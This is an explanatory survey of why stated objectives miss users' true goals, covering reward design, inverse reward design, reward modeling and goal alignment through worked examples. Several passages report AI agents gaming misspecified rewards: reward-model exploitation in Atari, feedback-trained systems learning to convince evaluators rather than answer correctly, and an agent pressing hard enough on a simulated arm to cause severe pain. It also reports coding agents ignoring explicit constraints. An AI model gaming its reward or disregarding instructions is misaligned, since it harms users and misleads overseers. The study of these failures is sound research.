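# Why stated objectives miss what users want: causes beyond the difficulty of writing reward functions

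## What a misspecified objective is and where the error can enter

Objective misspecification is a problem in artificial intelligence in which an agent does what its user told it to do but not what the user wanted. An agent is any AI system that acts on an objective, such as a household robot or a chatbot with access to a bank account. The specified objective is what the user gives the agent, which may be a reward function, a goal, an instruction or feedback on earlier behaviour. The true goal is what the user wants achieved, including everything left unsaid. Researchers dispute whether users always have a true goal. An objective is misspecified if an agent could fulfil it completely without achieving the true goal.

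### Rewards, policies and a vacuum cleaner

Much of the theory models tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that assigns a number to each state or action, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much. A policy is a rule saying which action the agent takes in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's task as finding the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

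A vacuum cleaner shows how this goes wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall a textbook case in which the designer rewards the machine for the action of cleaning up dirt. Give it two states, a dirty floor and a clean one, and three actions. Cleaning a dirty floor makes it clean and earns 1. Emptying the bag onto a clean floor makes it dirty and earns 0. Waiting changes nothing and earns 0. Let every action work with certainty and set $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting from a dirty floor, a policy of cleaning once and then waiting earns 1 in total. A policy of cleaning, dumping and cleaning again, for ever, earns

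$$1 + 0 + 0.9^2 + 0 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.3$$

So the optimal policy is to clean up the same dirt over and over. The program has no bug, but the owner wanted a clean floor and rewarded acts of cleaning instead. A reward of 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor would fix this, because cleaning and then waiting would earn 10, while the dumping cycle would still earn only 5.3. The flaw and the fix are easy to see in a world with two states, but real tasks have far more states than a person can check.

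An objective is misspecified if an agent could satisfy it without doing what the user wants, even if the agent happens to pick a good plan. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) call a goal misaligned if at least one sequence of actions reaches the stated goal but misses the true one. Their *Expectation Alignment* (2024) similarly counts a reward function as misspecified if at least one optimal policy breaks one of the user's expectations.

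### The value alignment problem

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time must first make certain that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The modern statement of the problem comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who asked how an agent can maximise value for a human when it does not initially know what the human values. They called this the value alignment problem and posed it as a two-player game.

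At the start, a state of the world and a parameter $\theta$ that fixes the reward function are drawn at random. The human sees $\theta$, but the agent has only a prior, which assigns a probability to each value $\theta$ might take. At every step, both see the state, act, and receive the same reward, so both gain when the human teaches the agent about $\theta$.

Even here, plain behaviour can mislead the agent. In the paper's example, the human wants paperclips, each worth $\theta$, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$. The human can first make two items, and the agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. A human who acts as if alone makes two paperclips. An agent that began with no idea of $\theta$ and treats this as expert behaviour concludes that $\theta$ lies between 0.5 and 1, takes the average of 0.75, and makes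 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to the human, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human would have done better to make one of each, giving up a little immediate value to show the agent that the preference was nearly even.

In this game, the human knows $\theta$ exactly, so misalignment comes entirely from the agent's ignorance of it. Anyone who could write down the correct reward function could simply program it in. Both players also share a single description of what actions do, so the game cannot represent a human who is mistaken about the agent.

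### Six ways to get the wrong rent payment

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) introduces an experiment on language models with an everyday case. A user asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot takes the quickest route and immediately spends everything in her current account, which triggers overdraft fees she has no money to pay. It fully achieves the specified objective, which is for the landlord to have the rent, but her true goal is for the landlord to have it at the end of the month, by credit card.

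Small changes to the story produce the same payment from quite different causes.

Suppose the bank's software accepts only a reward function. The user awards 10 points for the day the rent goes out, and the software applies a discount factor of 0.99 per day. Paying today is worth 10 points. Paying by card in thirty days is worth $10 \times 0.99^{30}$, or about 7.4, so the assistant pays today. To get the card payment, she must also set a penalty of more than about 2.6 points for going overdrawn, and she has no everyday basis for choosing that number. She knows what she wants and what the assistant can do, but she fails to state her objective correctly because she has to write it as a reward function.

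Now suppose the assistant accepts instructions in plain English, but the user has a wrong belief about it. She thinks it has her credit card details and the date her rent is due, when it can access only her current account. The instruction "pay my rent" looks complete to her because it could have only one result with the assistant she imagines.

She might instead have all the facts right and still mispredict what the assistant will choose. She knows it can use either account on any date, and she expects it to wait, as a careful person would. But the assistant is a planner that chooses the plan with the fewest steps, and an immediate transfer takes fewer steps than selecting the card and setting a date. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan distinguish this error from wrong beliefs about the agent's abilities. They also consider a user who predicts the agent's policy correctly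 but misjudges its results, since people are notoriously bad with probabilities. Such a user would know that the assistant would pay immediately but underestimate the chance that an electricity bill would be charged to the account the next morning.

An objective can also omit an implicit requirement, which is something a user wants but does not state because it seems obvious, unavoidable or impossible to violate. The user would never think to add "and leave me enough to eat". Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a person who asks for a cup of tea without mentioning water, because they cannot imagine tea made without it. Other requirements go unstated because the case never occurs to the user. Her salary has always refilled the account on the first of the month, so she does not say what should happen if her employer pays late, as it does this month.

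She may also not have decided what to do. Her card is close to its limit, she would rather not touch her savings, and the landlord might accept half now. "Pay my rent" was her way of starting on the problem. According to *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026), people often bring requests to AI systems before they have formed the intention behind them, and a system that executes straight away makes their decisions for them. It is then hard to say what the card payment failed to match, because she did not yet want that payment or any other.

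Finally, the user may have said enough and the assistant may have misread her. Suppose she writes "put the rent on my card", as she does every month, always meaning her credit card, and the assistant uses her debit card. A clerk who had seen last month's statement would have used the right one. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, report a real case in which a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate numbered pages, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. Misreadings can be hard to separate from omissions, though. In 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread a developer's intent, the researchers also found a consequential gap in the developer's prompt. Whether the user or the assistant is at fault then depends on how much a competent assistant should be able to fill in.

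Much of the research on value alignment has concentrated on the form of the objective, particularly on how hard reward functions are to write. Mechergui and Sreedharan object that the complexity of the specification mechanism is "just one of many reasons" why a user may misspecify an objective. They remove the reward function and all uncertainty about what actions do, so the user states only a goal, which people find much easier to state than a reward. Even then, a user who asks for tea can get tea made from the stale leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, so a perfect notation would not end the problem. But the argument does not show how often each cause operates, so it gives only limited support to the paper's stronger claim that the foundational cause is the gap between what users expect of an agent and what the agent does.

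### Slips and disobedience

Some failures look like these from the outside but need a different remedy. A programmer who types a minus sign instead of a plus has also produced an objective that an agent can fulfil with bad results. But the programmer will recognize the slip on seeing it, whereas the user in the rent story could reread her instruction, find nothing wrong with it, and send it again. A payment routine that transfers the money twice also contains a slip, but the slip is in carrying out the objective, which may have been good.

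Disobedience is another kind of error. If the user had written "credit card, on the 30th" and the assistant had emptied the current account anyway, better wording would not have helped. Disobedience is common in practice. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 38% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit constraint, for instance by turning a minimal database change into a full migration. In 27% it had misread the developer's intent, and in 18% it had written faulty code; one episode can have several of these labels. They attribute 36% of episodes to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and 15% to an underspecified instruction.

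Those last two figures are less certain than they appear. The cause could not be inferred from the log in another 27% of episodes, and the language model that assigned the causes matched expert judgement only 72% of the time. The figures also omit developers who fixed the agent's work without saying so. Still, counting every disappointed user as evidence of a misspecified objective would greatly overstate how often objectives are misspecified.

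A trained agent can also learn a goal other than the one its training signal rewarded, even when that signal is correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this error from a flawed specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses "goal misspecification" only for cases in which the goal given is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In the experiment it cites as an example, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them any better at answering correctly. The two errors can occur together, and fixing one does not fix the other. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that a system that optimised its objective perfectly would still be optimising the wrong thing if the objective was misspecified.

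Researchers disagree about which cause matters most. Some blame the difficulty of writing reward functions, while others blame users' mistaken picture of the agent, the impossibility of a complete objective, or the lack of any settled goal. Still others hold that specification is no longer the main obstacle. They differ on whether the user has a finished goal for the agent to recover and, if so, where that goal gets lost between the user's mind and the agent's behaviour.

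## The view that the main difficulty is writing the reward function

A reward function has to give a number to everything an agent might do, and people rarely think of their goals that way. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues quote an earlier remark that it is hard to say in dollars how bad a scuffed wall or a dropped fork is. A designer still has to give each one a number. The agent then maximises the total over hundreds or thousands of steps, so one slightly wrong number can change the whole plan. On this view, the designer of the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner knew what the owner wanted and what the machine could do, and went wrong only in turning the goal of a clean floor into numbers.

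The best evidence for the view comes from people who write reward functions as part of their work. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by maximising reward. 92% of them had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which means writing one, training an agent on it, watching what happens and adjusting the numbers. The researchers then tested how well this process works.

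### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Their test was a simulated world called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls between them. On each of 200 steps, it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it relieves hunger for one step. On every step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be fed on as many steps as possible.

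A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A correct one is easy to state: 1 when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. But agents can be slow to learn from a reward they seldom receive, so designers usually add points for useful intermediate steps such as drinking, which is called reward shaping.

Booth and colleagues first let each of the four numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. After they dropped the functions that clearly rewarded the wrong thing, 5,196 remained. They trained agents ten times on each function and ranked the functions by how often the agents were fed. The ranking depended heavily on the training settings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation between rankings was only 0.07 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 for two different learning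 rates. With one function, agents spent between 5,000 and 20,000 steps fed over the whole of training when the discount factor was 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 when it was 0.8.

Thirty experts from four US research universities, most of them graduate students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a small bonus for the best results. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a function that failed to encode the task, because when food and water were in opposite corners, the optimal policy under that function was not the one they wanted. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions were valid. Of the 22 experts who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that a function they had discarded did far better than their final choice with at least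 one of three standard algorithms.

Only the 53% counts misspecified objectives, since an overfitted function may still have the right optimal policy but be hard for other algorithms to learn from. The 53% is remarkable because almost everything favoured the experts. They knew the exact goal, so unsettled wishes and forgotten requirements can't explain their errors. They needed to set only four numbers, and they could train an agent and look at the result. They had just an hour, and one gridworld is a narrow test, but real tasks need far more than four numbers.

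### How sensible scores add up to the wrong plan

The experts thought aloud as they worked, and Booth and colleagues analysed the transcripts. Most (83%) set rewards by judging how good each state was. They gave the best state 1, the worst −1, and the others something in between. Only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating over time.

An invented example, simpler than the real simulation, shows why this goes wrong. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for each step on which it is fed, 0.9 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both hungry and thirsty. These rewards look sensible and are in the right order. For simplicity, assume that there is no discounting, that thirst returns exactly ten steps after the last drink, and that an agent that drinks on every step never gets thirsty.

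Put the food three steps from the water. A round trip takes three steps to walk there, seven to eat, three to walk back thirsty and one to drink:

$$3(0.9) + 7(1) + 3(-1) + 0.9 = 7.6$$

An agent that spends the same 14 steps drinking earns

$$14(0.9) = 12.6$$

If the food is nine steps away, the agent has time for one meal before thirst returns, and the 20-step trip earns

$$9(0.9) + 1 + 9(-1) + 0.9 = 1$$

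against 18 for drinking. Over 200 steps, the drinker collects 180 points in either layout, while the agent that fetches food collects about 109 in the first and 10 in the second. The optimal policy is to stand at the water and never eat.

Lowering the 0.9 to 0 fixes this only when the food is nearby. A trip then earns $7 - 3 = 4$ and drinking earns nothing, so the agent eats, and a designer who tested only this layout would think the problem was solved. When the food is nine steps away, a trip earns $1 - 9 = -8$, so the agent stays at the water again.

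One of the experts submitted a function with this flaw. It gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one need met, and 1 for having both met. By the same simplified arithmetic, a trip to nearby food earns 8.85 against 7 for drinking, and a trip to distant food earns 5.55 against 10. Booth and colleagues found that the function was valid with food and water in adjacent corners and invalid with them in opposite ones. The participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect points at the water.

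### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent could allow for the possibility that its reward function works only in the cases its designers considered. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward rather than as its definition.

In their model, every route $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass or on dirt. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, one per feature, and the reward for a route is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes down $\tilde w$ while picturing a training world $\tilde M$. The probability of writing $\tilde w$ is

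$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The term $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the designer's estimate of how likely the agent is to take route $\xi$ if it receives $\tilde w$. The designer is more likely to write a function if it produces better behaviour in the training world, judged by the true reward. The number $\beta$ sets how skilled the designer is. At 0, every function is equally likely, and at high values the designer almost always picks one of the best. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine this formula with a prior over $w^*$, which gives a probability for each candidate true reward.

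In the paper's main example, a designer called Alice wants an agent to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map has dirt, grass and a target, but the real world also has lava, which she didn't consider. No route on the training map touches lava, so its feature is always zero there and the lava weight in $w^*$ drops out of the formula. Alice's function therefore gives the agent no new information about lava.

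Knowing this is not enough to keep the agent out of the lava. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each step gives a reward of −1, that a route across a patch of lava takes four steps and a detour takes eight, and that crossing the patch adds either −10 or +10 with equal probability. The expected reward is −4 for the lava route and −8 for the detour, so an agent that maximises expected reward walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the agent plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The lava route's total is then −14, and the agent takes the detour.

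In their simulations this worked reliably when the agent had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. It also helped in a harder version in which the agent saw only 50 noisy measurements per square and had no category for lava. Results were worse when Alice's function used a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will also walk past a pot of gold, and the researchers expected that agents would eventually need to ask the designer questions.

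*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extended the method to designers who write a separate reward function for each training environment. The agent treats these functions as evidence about a single true reward, so the designer does not have to find one function that works in every environment.

Booth and colleagues' results only partly support this approach. They count the results in its favour because so many of their experts' functions worked in some layouts and not in others, but the formula assumes a designer who chooses a function for the behaviour it leads to and makes errors in no particular direction. Experts who rank states by how pleasant they are make the same error every time, and five of the 30 wrote functions that failed even in the easy layouts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that they had not modelled such systematic errors. They also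 assumed that the agent knows how the designer expects it to behave, and the inference can fail when the agent and designer have different models of the world.

### Learning the reward from feedback

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed another remedy, a research programme in which the user only judges what the agent does, without having to supply numbers. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the agent learns to maximise the network's output while the user continues to give feedback. The programme depends on the assumptions that machine learning can pick up a user's intentions accurately enough, much as it learned to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either, and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

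The feedback often consists of comparisons: a person watches two clips and picks the better one. In the standard version, as Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a clip with total reward $R_1$ wins against one with total reward $R_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the total rewards for two clips are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Any error in how the formula describes human choice ends up in the learned reward.

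Leike and colleagues include results from an earlier Atari experiment by Ibarz and others that show how the method fails. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward predicted by the model kept rising, but the agent's actual game score collapsed because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rated highly. Continued feedback makes this less likely, since the user can correct each loophole as the agent finds it. Even so, Leike and colleagues call this kind of gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. A user who gives feedback no longer has to choose a penalty for scuffed walls, but the agent still maximises a reward function that can be wrong.

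### Goals that no reward function can express

Leike and colleagues also give a short proof that a correct reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour does. Their function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in the set of all acceptable histories. The proof is valid but no use to a designer, who would need to know all the acceptable histories in advance. The reward also depends on everything the agent has done, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action and sometimes on the next state.

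Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no correct Markov reward at all. Here is a version of one of their examples. An agent goes back and forth between two rooms, whatever it does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. The user wants a different colour in each room and does not mind which goes where. Write $V_{RB}$ for the total reward from always pressing red in the first room and blue in the second, and likewise for the other three policies. A Markov reward scores each press separately, so

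$$V_{RB} + V_{BR} = V_{RR} + V_{BB}$$

because the same presses, with the same discounting, appear on both sides. If the two acceptable policies both beat the two unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger, which is impossible. "Always move in the same direction, whichever you like" fails for a similar reason on a grid where the state is only the agent's position.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found that nearly every setting produced some sets that no Markov reward could express. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise. Finally, they showed that a task can have a correct reward in each of several environments but no single reward that is correct in all of them.

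*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and shows that a Markov reward can capture the goal if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. Four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory: the person can compare any two options, has no circular preferences, does not reverse a preference when both options are mixed with the same third one, and finds any middle option exactly as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one. The fifth condition, which is new, is that adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the gap in value between them by some factor but may not reverse their order. The button task breaks this condition because the better second press is blue after red and red after blue. Goals with a constraint, such as going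 as fast as possible while keeping average risk below a limit, can violate two of the classic axioms.

These results strengthen the case against reward functions as a notation, but probably not by much. The button task has a correct reward if the agent remembers its last press, so the designer has to notice that the state needs a memory. The limits also don't explain the mistakes of Booth's experts, because their goal had a correct Markov reward that fits in one line.

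### Helping the designer, or replacing the designer

Most recent work keeps reward functions and tries to make them easier to write. One approach is assisted reward design, which He and Dragan proposed in 2021. As Booth and colleagues describe it, the method searches for environments in which the current reward leads to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can then revise the reward. In Hungry Thirsty, the method would show the designer the opposite-corner layout before the hour ended.

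A designer can also check a reward function against examples without training an agent. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert looks at pairs of recorded behaviours and says which of each pair is better. The reward function ranks the same pairs by total reward, and the score is

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

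where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two agree, $Q$ the number on which they disagree, $X_0$ the number tied only under the reward function and $Y_0$ the number tied only for the expert. With 15 pairs, 12 agreements and no ties, the score is $(12 - 3)/15 = 0.6$. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps by having eleven practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. All of them saw the total reward that their weights gave to each recorded landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six people's reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower mental workload. The difference was statistically significant, but with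 groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The coefficient didn't save much labour, since participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

So the researchers turned the coefficient into something a learning algorithm can maximise directly. With a reward trained on 148 comparisons, 70% of attempts landed on the pad, against 50% for the standard method of learning from comparisons, though the difference could be due to chance. The simulation's own handwritten reward function achieved 100%. The new method did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where it learned from comparisons of lap times. Its cars lapped in about 271 seconds, against 276 with the default reward.

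Other researchers have language models write the reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each function, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one such run, a model wrote eight functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The agent trained on the best function succeeded 89% of the time, and the agent trained on the worst never succeeded. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six of these methods under equal conditions and tested 30 design choices. Only four of the choices clearly helped, all of them simple, such as giving the model a summary of the feedback. A modest search over similarly simple choices produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall.

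This result does not settle the matter, because a high score did not reliably mean that the agent did what people wanted. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done so naturally. On simple manipulation tasks, their ratings of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score, but for simulated humanoids the correlation was only 0.26. Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than three quarters of the available benchmark reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards and rocking on the spot. In an assistive task, an agent with a good score for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters are very few, but a patient clearly would not want this.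 The language models had become good at writing rewards that raised the benchmark score, which was itself a reward function that people had written badly.

### A mistake about rewards or a mistake about agents

Booth's study remains the strongest evidence that writing reward functions is hard, but it can also be read as evidence that agents use scores differently from how people mean them. The experts who ranked the four states seem to have used scores to rate how good each state was. A human helper told that being hungry but not thirsty was worth 0.9 and being fed was worth 1 would understand that being fed is better, and would go and find food. The agent adds up the scores over 200 steps, so it stays at the water.

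One could blame this on the notation, since using it correctly means working out long sums in advance for every layout the agent might face, and hardly anyone can do that. One could equally blame the experts' false belief about how the agent would choose. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat such beliefs as a cause of misspecification in their own right, and they could mislead a user who never wrote a number. A study could separate the two explanations by asking designers to predict the agent's plan before training it. A designer who expects the agent to eat, and gets one that only drinks, has misunderstood the agent, while one who foresees the endless drinking but cannot find numbers to prevent it is struggling with the notation. Booth's transcripts suggest that both kinds of designer exist. Most of the experts never mentioned accumulation, but the participant who warned about points piling up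 at the water still submitted a function that rewarded waiting there.

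## The view that users misjudge what the agent can and will do

Mechergui and Sreedharan see mistaken expectations like those of Booth's experts as the root of misspecification. Users write objectives for the agent they imagine, but the real agent may have different abilities or choose its plans differently.

### An idea that began with explanation

The argument grew out of human-aware AI, which is research on agents that keep a model of what their users believe. This research first studied agents whose sensible behaviour baffles the people watching them. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its body. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Tucking the arm looks pointless to a user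 who doesn't know about the balance problem.

This user doesn't realize that driving requires a tucked arm and a lowered body, or that tucking the arm also lowers the body. But the agent only needs to explain that driving requires a tucked arm. Once the user believes this, the four-step plan is the shortest one that works in the user's model too. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term "model reconciliation" for finding the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes the agent's plan the best one in that model.

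The agent could instead behave as the user expects, but that can make its routes worse. A follow-up with the same main title, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), used a mock search-and-rescue task in which the human commander's map is out of date. Routes that looked best on the old map scored 16 on average, where lower is better. The agent's own best routes scored 5.5. Explaining these took about 2.5 map corrections. The researchers had 27 people play the commander and judge whether each route was the best available or only workable. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged correctly.

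Sreedharan and Kambhampati apply the same framework to objectives in *Revisiting Value Alignment Through the Lens of Human-Aware AI*. They criticize most work on value alignment for sidelining the human or making unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with agents. In *Human-aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) describes value alignment as the inverse of explanation. An agent that explains itself moves the user's expectations towards its plan, whereas an agent that aligns itself works out what the user expected and tries to deliver it.

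Sreedharan names three asymmetries that can make an agent's behaviour differ from what the user expects. The first is in knowledge, since the user may be wrong about the agent's abilities or the current state of the world. The second is in inference. Two parties with the same facts can reach different decisions because people reason with limited time and memory, while an agent may search thousands of plans or plan very poorly. The third is in vocabulary. An agent that cannot tell good tea bags from bad ones cannot interpret a request for good ones, however clearly the user states it.

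### Taking away rewards, chance and learning

Mechergui and Sreedharan remove several possible causes of misspecified objectives from the problem they study. They replace the reward function with a plain goal, make every outcome certain, and give the agent exact knowledge of what its actions do, so it has nothing to learn about the world. A single plan is then enough, and nobody has to infer a general reward function from examples of behaviour. If users still misspecify their objectives in this setting, the cause must be something else.

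What remains is classical planning. Its basic unit is the fluent, a fact that can be true or false, such as "the tea is made". A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment, so ten fluents allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, along with a list of fluents it makes true and a list it makes false. If the preconditions hold in state $s$, action $a$ leads to the state

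$$(s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

Pouring out a full kettle, for example, deletes "the kettle is full" and adds "the cup is full". A goal is also a set of fluents, and any state that contains all of them satisfies it. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to such a state, and its cost here is the number of actions.

Write $G^H$ for the goal the user states and $G^*$ for the true goal. Let $T(\pi, I^R, D^R)$ be the state the agent reaches by carrying out the sequence $\pi$, where $I^R$ is the actual initial state and $D^R$ describes what the agent's actions really do. The stated goal is misaligned if some sequence $\pi$ exists for which

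$$T(\pi, I^R, D^R) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad T(\pi, I^R, D^R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

This definition is very strict. If the user wants the kitchen window to stay intact, then "make tea" is misaligned whenever the agent can make tea and then break the window, even if no efficient planner would do so. Nearly every ordinary request is misaligned by this definition, though most of them turn out fine.

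The definition also leaves out the user's beliefs. It compares the stated goal with the true one in the agent's real world, so a user who understands the agent perfectly but forgets to mention something still counts as having given it a misaligned goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan nevertheless conclude that the inability to model the agent correctly "lies at the heart of all value alignment problems", a conclusion that has to rest on their example, since the definition does not support it.

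### Good tea on a high shelf

Suppose a user asks for tea and the agent makes it from stale leaves because those were the nearest. Suppose the user also offers guidance as a complete plan, which is to fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user does not know that the agent cannot climb ladders.

An agent that tried to follow the plan would get stuck at the ladder. But the plan still contains useful information, provided the agent knows what the user believes. It can run the plan in the user's model, where climbing works, and look at the final state. In that state the tea is made, it contains water and good leaves, the ladder stands by the cupboard and the agent has used it. The user thinks this plan would deliver everything they want, so the true goal must lie somewhere within that state. If $S$ is the final state in the user's model,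 then

$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S$$

The stated goal is a lower bound on what the user wants, and $S$ is an upper bound. An agent that can bring about everything in $S$ by its own methods is certain to satisfy the user, even without knowing which parts mattered. Its behaviour can look nothing like the user's plan as long as the outcome matches. For instance, it might get the leaves down with a long-handled grabber. In a 2023 preprint, Mechergui and Sreedharan explicitly assume that the user cares only about the final state. Extra fluents such as "the agent used the ladder" can still express wishes about the method, and negative ones such as "the window is not broken" can express wishes to avoid side effects.

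The ladder makes this a good example of how to learn from a mistaken user, but it is a weaker example of a mistake causing a misspecification. The user's false belief spoils the plan but does not explain why the user asked for "tea" and left out the leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow that the user may just have forgotten, or overlooked the possibility of bad leaves.

Sreedharan gives another version that fits the claim better. The good tea bags are on a shelf beside the agent and the bad ones are in the next room. The user assumes any sensible agent would take the nearer ones, so does not specify which to use. But the agent cannot reach the shelf, so it fetches the bad ones. The user's false belief causes the omission, because a user who knew the agent could not reach the shelf would have said which tea bags to use.

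### Asking about the water

If an agent suspects that a request is incomplete, it could ask, "Are you sure you only need me to make tea?" Mechergui and Sreedharan say such questions are bound to fail. The user checks the request against the same understanding of the task that produced it. The user assumes that tea always contains water, so they see nothing missing and answer yes.

Anyone can answer the odd question "Would you mind if the tea was not made with water?", which raises a possibility the user would never have come up with alone. But the agent has to find such possibilities, and a kitchen contains an enormous number of them. The upper bound makes the list finite, since only fluents in $S$ that the user has not already stated can be missing from the goal.

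The algorithm begins with two checks. If the agent cannot achieve even the stated goal, it reports that no plan exists. If it can achieve everything in $S$, it does so without asking questions. Otherwise it must ask questions, and it tries to ask the most useful ones first.

To do this it estimates how likely each fluent $f$ is to belong to the true goal:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat\pi_f)|}$$

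Here $C(\pi^H)$ is the length of the user's plan, and $C(\hat\pi_f)$ is the length of the shortest plan, in the user's model, that achieves the stated goal together with $f$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent assumes that users choose efficient plans. If wanting $f$ would explain a detour in the user's plan, then the user probably wants $f$.

As a made-up example, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the user's plan has six steps: fetch the ladder, place it, climb it, take the good leaves, boil water and brew. Using the stale leaves would take only three steps.

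| Fluent | Shortest plan that includes it | Difference from six | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaves in the tea | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent has used the ladder | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder stands by the cupboard | 5 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Water in the tea | 3 | 3 | 0.05 |

The formula correctly ranks good leaves first, but it ranks using the ladder equally high, because wanting either one would explain the three extra steps. Every plan for tea includes water, so wanting water explains no detour and the formula ranks it last, even though the user would be appalled to get tea without it. This low ranking does little harm, because the agent keeps every fluent it has not asked about among its targets and so will use water without asking as long as it can.

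The agent then scores each question by how much the answer would settle. The score is

$$p(f \in G^*)\,V(\text{yes}) + \big(1 - p(f \in G^*)\big)\,V(\text{no})$$

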